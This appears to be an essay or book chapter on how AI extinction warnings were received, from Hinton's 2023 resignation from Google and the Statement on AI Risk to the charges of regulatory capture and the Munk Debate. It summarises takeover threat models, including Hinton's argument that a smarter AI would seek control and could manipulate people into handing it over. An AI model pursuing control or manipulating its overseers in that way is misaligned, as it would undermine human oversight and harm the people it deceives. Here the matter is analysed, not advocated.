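Narayanan and Gebru had a point about the letter, which mentioned propaganda and unemployment but not discrimination by automated systems or the low-paid workers who label data for them. If politicians have limited time for AI, a letter that directs their attention to runaway machines could leave them less time for these problems.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present harms such as discrimination were also "deeply concerning" and that work on the two kinds of risk was "not mutually exclusive". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Russell gave the BBC a list of reasons that began with disinformation, lost jobs and plagiarism and ended with loss of control. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much the same worries as the critics.

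So the objection was fairer as a criticism of the letter than of the people who signed it. It is harder to say whether the letter took attention from present harms. The institute reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to press governments to act on UNESCO's principles for AI ethics. In that case the letter would have helped, but this is one example, from an interested party.

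The critics of 2015 had said that the people giving the warning knew nothing about AI. Narayanan did not make that argument, which would have been hard to defend when Bengio and Russell had signed the letter.

### Prince Harry and the "godfathers"

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched another appeal with a similar mix of signatories. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists human extinction as the last of several concerns, but the statement itself doesn't mention it. Signing it is therefore good evidence that someone wants a prohibition, but weaker evidence that they fear extinction.

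This time Hinton signed, along with Bengio, Russell and Frank Wilczek, the physicist who co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also named Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and an adviser to the Pope. It didn't mention Musk. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute sent out that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the total later passed 134,000.

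Four of six news headlines led with Prince Harry: *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* (2025) and one from Gizmodo. The other two, SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) and one from The Daily Beast, led with the scientists.

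| | March 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines compared | 12 | 6 |
| Led with a celebrity | 9 (Musk) | 4 (Prince Harry) |
| Mentioned Hinton, Bengio or the "godfathers" of AI | 0 | 4 |

Editors still tended to begin with the most famous name, but they now often put the researchers in the headline too, probably in part because Hinton had won a Nobel Prize in 2024 and was much better known by then.

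The institute gave the two groups different roles. Its announcement quoted Bengio first, calling him "the world's most cited AI scientist", and introduced Harry and Meghan as "digital safety advocates". Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", a statement of values that requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gordon-Levitt said what he thought most people wanted. The demand for public buy-in made such contributions relevant, because AI researchers aren't the only people who can speak to what the public will accept. But Fry went beyond values and public opinion when he asserted that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control, which experts dispute.

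The famous names also seem to have been meant to reach new audiences, particularly across party lines. In its newsletter, the institute asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement on its website and told readers that Bengio and Hinton were widely regarded as "godfathers" of modern AI. The site might not have covered a statement from computer scientists alone, but its coverage doesn't show whether readers were persuaded.

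## Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the March letter. He didn't want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked for Google, and he thought a pause would fail because China wouldn't join it. The first reason no longer applied after he resigned, which The New York Times first reported on 1 May 2023. A commenter in the forum thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* soon called him the "most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk".

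### A week of interviews

Cade Metz of the Times had interviewed Hinton at his home in Toronto the week before. Hinton, who was 75, said that part of him now regretted his life's work. He used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer did. His immediate worry was that fake photos, videos and text would flood the internet. He also worried about lost jobs and, further off, a threat to humanity.

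Hinton corrected the story on Twitter the same day. He wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", but that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted "very responsibly". In later tweets, collected by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, he said that perhaps he had over-reacted and was "just correcting a nuance".

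Metz had in fact given much the same reason as Hinton, that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks. But Metz also wrote that Hinton had held back his criticism of companies until he quit, and that Google was now racing to release chatbots. Readers could easily connect the two, and many assumed Hinton was criticizing Google, according to IET's *View from Washington*, a commentary for engineers.

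Over the next four days, Hinton repeated the warning on CNN, by video at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, and on PBS. By 4 May, Royle (2023) had reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that Elon Musk and the White House had both sought his advice.

### What he claimed

Hinton predicted that AI would become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He expected such systems to seek control once they could set their own subgoals, because control helps with almost any other goal. He thought people might not be able to stop them, and that humanity could be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

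Hinton's point about control is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in plainer words. In the PBS interview *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society* (Bennett and Cuevas), his example of a subgoal was finding a taxi when you want to get to the airport. He said a much smarter system wouldn't need robots to gain control because it could manipulate people, much as a parent offers a choice of peas or cauliflower to a two-year-old who doesn't realise they could refuse both.

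His reason for thinking that such systems were close came from his own field. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a forum post with transcripts of several interviews, includes the fullest version. A large language model had about one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain, yet Hinton thought it knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person. He inferred that backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, might be a better way of learning than whatever method the brain uses.

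Digital systems can also pool what they learn, whereas people have to teach one another slowly, in words. If 10,000 copies of a model are trained on different data, they can average the changes to their connections, so each copy benefits from what all of them learned.

This shows that neural networks can store and share knowledge very efficiently. It doesn't show that they learn more from the same experience, since a chatbot's training data contains far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It also doesn't show how likely a takeover is, and Hinton was reluctant to say. When Lazarus (2023) pressed him for a number in *The godfather of AI*, he answered that if you have two alternatives and understand very little, you should say 50 percent. His answer is better read as an admission of ignorance than as an estimate, and he called the rule behind it a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher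 Blaise Pascal.

His views on what to do were less settled. He told Metz that companies shouldn't scale up the technology further until they understood whether they could control it. At the conference he said it might be sensible to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, and on PBS he said stopping would be a big mistake. His most consistent proposal was to put about as much effort into keeping AI under control as into making it more powerful.

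### "Godfather", not "Hinton"

Eight headlines from that week show how editors introduced him:

- The New York Times, online: "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead"
- The New York Times, front page of 2 May: "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", as quoted in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023)
- The Verge: "'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears about his life's work"
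- BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*
- Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023)
- CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, which continues "to talk about the tech's potential dangers"
- WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*, a CNN report on a local station's site
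- The Spectator, above Lazarus's interview: "The godfather of AI: why I left Google"

Of the eight headlines, only the BBC's named Hinton. All eight said or implied that he had helped to create AI, and seven mentioned that he had left Google. In 2014 editors had put Hawking's name in headlines because readers knew it. Most readers had presumably never heard of Hinton, so editors used his credentials and resignation to show why he mattered.

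The Associated Press called sounding the alarm about AI a "popular pastime", taken up by Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but said that the concerns of insiders were drawing "particular attention". In 2018, Martin Ford had dismissed Musk, Kissinger and a third person as not being AI experts.

Hinton's resignation, as well as his expertise, probably helped make him the face of the issue. On 25 March, when GPT-4 was already out and he was still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". That interview didn't have the same effect as the similar warning he gave five weeks later, when he resigned. The comparison isn't clean, because he was milder in March (asked whether he shared the concern that AI could be massively dangerous, he said "I do a bit") and the Times put the later warning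 on its front page.

Celebrities were now repeating a scientist's warning, rather than the reverse. The rapper Snoop Dogg repeated Hinton's claim that AI was not safe, and Hinton responded, "Snoop gets it", as quoted in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023).

### What the warning cost him

No first-wave celebrity had Hinton's record in AI. In 2012 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for their company. He also said that he had changed his mind, had regrets, and had given up his post to speak. Each of these statements sounds as if it went against his own interests, though some did so more than others.

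Hinton probably gave up little by leaving Google. He had worked there part-time for a decade, and he told the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." At the conference he gave his age as the first reason for leaving, saying that his memory was worse and that he forgot to do things when he programmed. He told Lazarus that his reasons were "complicated". One was that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves. Another was that he wanted to praise Google and would be more credible if he didn't work there.

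He then praised Google, saying it had behaved responsibly by holding back its chatbots for years and had "no choice" but to release them once OpenAI's technology went to Microsoft. This praise is somewhat at odds with his remark to CNN, reported by Korn, that he wanted to "blow the whistle". An opinion piece in West Hawaii Today (2023) objected that his exit looked "nothing like whistle-blowing", because a real whistleblower would reveal what was happening inside Google. The objection to the word is fair, but Hinton was warning about where the whole technology was heading, and he didn't need company secrets to do that.

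Hinton's regret was also weaker than it sounded. The Times reported that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, which the BBC shortened to say he "regretted his work". But he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", and said that working on AI had been a wise decision at the time because the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant. He has since sounded more pessimistic. In November 2026, a TechRadar headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*, quoted him on whether AI had been worth inventing.

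In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he said, he had believed that brains were better. One reason for the switch was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Another was that GPT-4 solved a puzzle he hadn't expected it to solve. In the puzzle, a house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and every room must be white within two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow.

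Admitting that your life's work may endanger everyone hurts a scientist's reputation, though the claim that neural networks may outdo the brain also flatters Hinton, who championed them. He also had a financial stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, criticized such warnings. O'Brien (2023) mentions the investment in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, but none of the eight headlines did. Speakers become more believable when an audience sees them give something up, and most people saw that Hinton had quit his job.

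### The replies that no longer worked

Critics could no longer answer that the person giving the warning didn't work on AI. Two computer scientists made related arguments on Twitter that week. Melanie Mitchell suggested asking cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence, instead of AI researchers. Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist". Pedro Domingos wrote that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton answered that most people had once thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop a much smarter system from manipulating us into giving it control. Hinton didn't dispute the claim about most AI researchers, although the surveys by Grace and colleagues gave it little support.

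Critics still argued that nobody could show how existing software would lead to disaster. Aidan Gomez, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, told the Associated Press that the fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". Many of Hinton's students and colleagues called the threat hypothetical, and Yann LeCun disputed it publicly. Because experts now disagreed, readers could no longer settle the matter by asking who worked in the field.

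Hinton also acknowledged some limits to his expertise, as Ballantyne thinks an expert should. He told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy. He didn't always stay within those limits. He told Lazarus there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, which is a confident forecast about politics.

### Colleagues who had spoken earlier

The new objections came mostly from women who had left Google after raising concerns about AI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led its ethical AI team and co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over that paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The company forced Mitchell out soon afterwards. Meredith Whittaker had organised employees against a military drone contract, and says Google pushed her out in 2019, which Google denies. By 2023 she was president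 of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru criticised what Hinton was saying and what he had failed to do at Google. Mitchell told the Associated Press that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade there, especially after Gebru left. Whittaker was harsher, calling his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* and saying she hadn't seen him at any of the protests. Gebru told Rolling Stone that he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. In The Guardian's *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (2023), she argued more generally that talk of an AI takeover "ascribes agency to a tool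 rather than the humans building the tool", and so lets companies avoid responsibility.

On 2 May, a CNN interviewer put the second criticism to Hinton, asking whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. He answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious", and that it was easier to speak up after leaving. Whittaker replied that he wasn't wrong "if personal ease is your metric", but that employees who organise have more power than one who leaves.

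Hinton's later answers were more careful. On PBS he said he didn't want to distract from bias, discrimination or fake news, which people should also work on. He said many others were already discussing those risks and he wanted to add another. In August he told Rolling Stone that he still thought replacement by smarter machines was the more serious threat, but that people urgently needed to confront bias and discrimination. Hinton said he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had stayed silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

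This answers the first complaint better than the second. Until shortly before he left, Hinton had thought superhuman AI was decades away, so he could hardly have warned in 2020 that it was close. But he didn't need to believe in a takeover to defend a colleague's right to publish. Olson recalls in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner* that The New Yorker reported Hinton discussing in 2015 how politicians might use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he kept working on it, he said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He had evidently worried about some harms for years. Hinton declined to answer Olson's questions.

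Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker had given up more than Hinton, and much earlier in their careers, yet he got the front page. The Daily Dot reported that many people in technology were pointing this out. Whittaker attributed this partly to sex and race, describing the response to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". She may be right, but the women were also making a different claim, mostly before ChatGPT gave the public a reason to care about language models. The difference in coverage at least suggests that reporters valued Hinton's standing in the field more than what he had given up.

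Hinton's departure may have influenced people in the industry. Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tweeted that she often thought about when she would quit and could already tell that his move would influence her.

### The radiologists

Critics also pointed to Hinton's record as a forecaster. At a Toronto conference in 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton spoke with "extraordinary confidence" and that neither Bengio nor Richard Sutton, who were on stage with him, challenged the statement.

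When Hinton resigned, a forum commenter who knew only his forecast about radiologists asked for others in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* In October 2024, a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that since "picking on radiologists" Hinton had moved on to existential risk. The trainee admitted not being in a position to disprove the new warning.

Ten years after the forecast, radiologists are in short supply. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number working in the United States has grown by about 10 percent and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said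 he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's mistake about radiologists was partly about machines and partly about jobs. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, American public insurance pays only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and cheaper scans have increased demand. Hinton knew much less about hospitals than about neural networks, which makes this a good example of epistemic trespassing. The mistake should lower confidence in his forecasts of how AI will change society, including, in part, his forecast of an AI takeover. It is weaker evidence against his forecasts of how quickly AI itself will improve, where he made the opposite mistake for most of his career by expecting slower progress than occurred. He was also much less certain in 2023 than in 2016. He expects AI smarter than people to arrive between 2028 and 2043, a period that hasn't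 begun yet.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton was still defending his predictions in October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked them. That month, Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

### The Nobel Prize

On 4 October 2023, after he had also signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that he was "quite optimistic that people are listening", according to CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who shared the stage, agreed. Hinton said people understood there was a "whole bunch of problems", and his own list included joblessness, fake news and battle robots. People could take those problems seriously without accepting the claim about extinction. On the same day,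 Gomez published a blog post calling existential fear a distraction.

A year later, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton for research on artificial intelligence. Until then, reporters had conveyed his standing by calling his Turing Award the "Nobel Prize of computing", as Metz, Lazarus and CP24 did. After he won the Nobel, PBS added a note about it to the page with his May 2023 interview.

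News articles still used Hinton's old nickname in 2026. Oliveto (2026), in *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast' If It Gets Smarter*, introduced him as a Nobel laureate known as the "Godfather of AI". Kennedy's (2026) headline, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, used only the nickname. The podcast introduction to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* mentions both prizes but suggests that he may be even more famous for leaving Google to give his warning.

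Hinton received the Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, not for forecasts about them, so it raised his standing but added no evidence about extinction. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and was still wrong about vitamin C. The prize also made Hinton's mistakes more newsworthy. In May 2025, Radiology Business ran the headline *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, which identified him by the prize rather than by name.

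## The Statement on AI Risk and the dispute among deep learning pioneers

Hinton was only one researcher, and critics could treat him as an exception. On 30 May 2023, four weeks after news broke that he had left Google, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction. More than 350 people had signed it, with Hinton's name first and Bengio's second. After that, nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders were worried. But several signatories ran AI companies, which gave critics a new objection.

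### Twenty-two words

The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they classed this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains little else. It gives no probability, date or policy, and no account of how AI would cause human extinction.

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the New York Times report, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Moshe Vardi had signed the much longer March letter despite disagreeing with almost every line.

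Heaven reports in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that Hendrycks also chose the word "extinction" over "existential risk" because the latter can mean different things to different people, and he wanted it to be clear that he wasn't talking about an economic crash.

A signature on this statement is therefore better evidence that someone took extinction seriously than a signature on the March letter or the January 2015 letter. But it doesn't show how likely the signer thought extinction was, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign as easily as someone who put it at one in two. The statement also covers deaths from a virus that terrorists design with AI's help, which wouldn't require AI to escape anyone's control. Krueger told O'Brien of the Associated Press that he wasn't "wedded to some particular kind of risk", though he thought the most controversial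 one was extinction by systems that get out of control.

Hendrycks wanted researchers to find out how many of their colleagues were worried. He told Roose that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken about the risk only in private. Krueger said that people used to mock him for his concern. In earlier confidential surveys, many researchers had given extinction a small but real chance, and some of them were now willing to be named.

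### Hinton first, Gates eighth

The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reads like a reply to the journalists who had written in 2015 that genuine AI researchers weren't worried. Its notable signatories include:

- authors of the standard textbooks on AI (Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig), deep learning (Bengio and Ian Goodfellow) and reinforcement learning (Andrew Barto)
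- the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio
- David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT

More than 100 of the signatories were professors of AI. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided the false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the March letter.

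The signature page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists each signatory under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". In October 2024, four of the first ten people listed were professors (Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang) and four ran or had co-founded AI companies (Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Sutskever). The other two were Congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates. Gates, who had made headlines in 2015 with five sentences on Reddit, was eighth and had the same label as the musician Grimes and an Apollo 9 astronaut.

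The list also includes researchers whom reporters had once quoted to calm people down. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell had played down the danger of an AI takeover in 2015, but both signed in 2023. Signing made them much harder to quote against the warning, though it doesn't prove that they changed their minds, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it.

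The labels were rough. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is listed as an AI scientist, while The Herald introduced her as a philosopher who specialises in the ethics of AI. A director of marketing science at Meta is also listed as one, but James Mickens, a professor of computer science at Harvard, is not. More importantly, the labels don't show who had money at stake. Amodei and Hassabis are both listed as "AI Scientists", which is fair, since both had been researchers, but they were also chief executives of companies that sold AI.

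### What editors put in the headline

The Center wanted readers to see a warning from scientists, but most editors presented it as a warning from companies. These are ten headlines from the week that followed:

- Insurance Journal's *Top AI CEOs, Experts Raise ‘Risk of Extinction’ From AI* (2023)
- DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)
- *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), in Fortune
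- IT Brew (2023), with a headline that began "AI CEOs sign statement"
- Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*
- the New York Times headline above Roose's report, with "Industry Leaders Warn"
- The Washington Post, with "tech leaders say"
- Ars Technica, with "OpenAI execs warn"
- TechCrunch, with "OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants"
- The Verge, with "Top AI researchers and CEOs warn"

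Only The Verge put researchers first. Two of the ten headlines named Altman, and none named Hinton or Bengio, who headed the list of signatories. Like the twelve headlines about the March letter, this sample is small and not random, but it again gave people from business more prominence than professors.

Editors had a reason to emphasize industry leaders. As Roose pointed out, it was unusual for them to argue that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks. A worried professor was less surprising, particularly after a month of interviews with Hinton. Still, the headlines gave many readers the impression that the warning came mainly from companies. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* was still attributing it to "Top Scientists".

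### The charge of self-interest

In 2015 Popular Science responded to Gates with a headline claiming that AI researchers knew better. In 2023 the same magazine suggested that the new warning "might be more of the same hype". Its criticism had shifted from the speakers' lack of expertise to their motives.

O'Brien reported that some critics thought the makers of AI, by warning about its power, were hyping their products and distracting people from more immediate regulation. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the "AI bros" to villains in *Scooby-Doo* who use a monster to scare people away from what they are really doing.

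The more detailed version concerns regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's. The argument goes like this:

1. Executives tell lawmakers that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Lawmakers respond by requiring a licence or expensive tests before anyone can release a powerful model.
3. The lawyers, testers and security staff cost roughly the same whether a company is large or small. A large company can easily afford them, and a start-up can't. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a further problem, because they can't control what people do with them later.
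4. Competitors drop out, and the companies that asked for the rules keep the market.

This was plausible, since Altman had just testified to the Senate in favour of regulation and supported a government licence for makers of the most advanced models.

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, he told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some of AI's risks to shut down competition and bring in strict regulation. He wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear for AI's future was that talk of overhyped risks such as extinction would help lobbyists get rules passed that suppress open-source software.

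Hinton replied on X that he didn't fit this conspiracy theory, because he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, though he also had other reasons. His reply counts against the claim that big companies had made up the danger, and so does the history of the idea. In an interview with The Hub, Max Tegmark traced the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control in the end.

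But Hinton's reply doesn't address Ng's fear about legislation, since companies can exploit a danger that other people sincerely believe in. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' support was not evidence for or against the Baptists' view of drink.

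### Professors and executives

The objection is much stronger against the executives than against the professors, because a licensing system would give Altman's company a market advantage but would not give Bengio one. Signing also required little of the companies, since the statement didn't commit them to any specific action. In March, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the six-month pause, which would have interrupted their work, but executives from all three signed the statement two months later.

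Some professors had interests of their own. Open Philanthropy pays for research on AI risk, and its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, signed the statement. Others worked for both a university and a company. The statement's page lists Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan at Princeton and Google DeepMind. Still, most of the professors would have gained little from a rule that kept start-ups out.

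Meta's leaders didn't sign the statement, and Insurance Journal reported that the Center had singled the company out for this. Meta published many of its models for anyone to download, so it had more to lose from licensing than OpenAI or Google did. This fits the view that companies' public statements followed their business plans, but it doesn't prove that the plans came first. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had dismissed the danger in 2015, long before Meta had such models to defend, and at least two Meta employees did sign.

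### The same charge in 2026

Three years later, in July 2026, tech workers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all of the first 1,134 signatories worked at companies building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, which LeCun had left by then.

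Critics could accuse the people on the list of self-interest, though not of being outsiders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In August David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In posts reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics of his proposals that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

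In the same exchange, Fortune reported, Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to expect all regulation to slow technology and end in regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple because the effect of regulation depends on its details.

Companies may also ask for rules because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Even a sincerely worried executive would therefore want a rule that binds everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers as seeing a race that they couldn't safely slow on their own. Since self-interest and sincere worry would both lead a company to ask for rules, the request is poor evidence of either.

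The details of a proposal are more informative, because they determine whom the rules would burden. A rule that slows down only the few companies able to build the strongest models would be a poor way to protect a monopoly, because it gives everyone else time to catch up. The critics' complaint fits a testing requirement better if it also applies to small developers. Whether new rules would entrench a company such as Anthropic therefore depends mostly on where the law sets its thresholds.

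### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the statement, the Canadian series Munk Debates filled Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the Turing Award winners Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides, Bengio for the motion with Tegmark, and LeCun against it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

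The Hub published interviews recorded before the debate, in which LeCun set out his case:

- Making AI safe is an ordinary engineering problem. Nobody has invented the design that will reach human-level intelligence, so asking how to make it safe now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.
- Such a system won't appear overnight. People will build it in steps, test weaker versions first and turn them off if necessary. If they can't make it safe, they won't build it.
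- Wanting to dominate others comes from evolution in a social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. Orangutans are clever and don't want to dominate anybody.
- Some people will use AI for harm, but the good people are more numerous and better funded, and will have better AI.

The point about orangutans doesn't address Bostrom and Hinton's argument that an AI could seek control without any desire to dominate, because control is useful for almost any goal. LeCun's comparison with turbojets is better, because engineers did make jet engines extremely safe. But they learned partly from crashes, and Tegmark worried that the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to learn from it.

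LeCun also conceded that systems such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word, are "intrinsically unsafe". This didn't worry him because he didn't believe that making them larger would lead to human-level intelligence, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. His reassurance therefore depends heavily on a technical forecast, since he agrees that human-level AI would be unsafe if companies built it by scaling up language models. The bet runs until June 2028, and in late 2026 the leading AI systems are still large language models.

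The two sceptics disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents, Bengio and Tegmark, who gave much the same answers. Von Wendt (2023), who roughly summarised the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, described himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark.

| | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, but important parts are missing | No |
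| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people use it to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, defenders will have better AI | No, it won't make existing threats much worse |

Mitchell and LeCun both rejected the warning, but their reasons conflicted. Mitchell was calm mainly because she thought superhuman AI was far off. LeCun thought it was coming and had a plan for keeping it docile, which nobody would need if Mitchell was right. Their agreement is less reassuring because each rejected the other's reason.

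Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners, because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes. The result is very weak evidence of persuasion. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had replied, and a three-point drop could easily come from differences in who replied. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Most of those who supported the motion beforehand apparently still did after hearing LeCun, a famous pioneer, reject it.

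### The argument in October

In an October 2023 paper on managing AI's risks, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio wrote in Canada's Globe and Mail that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. Within days Ng made his accusation, and he, Hinton and LeCun were answering one another online.

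LeCun took a position between Ng's and Hinton's. VentureBeat quoted a post in which he said that he hadn't used the word "lying" and that some of the technology leaders were genuinely worried. He thought they were wrong and had a "superiority complex" that led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. In the same post he praised his own employer for publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk".

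Ng also had a stake in the dispute. He ran an AI education company and a fund for AI start-ups, and he thought licensing would hurt start-ups. The researchers remained friends despite their disagreement. Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio.

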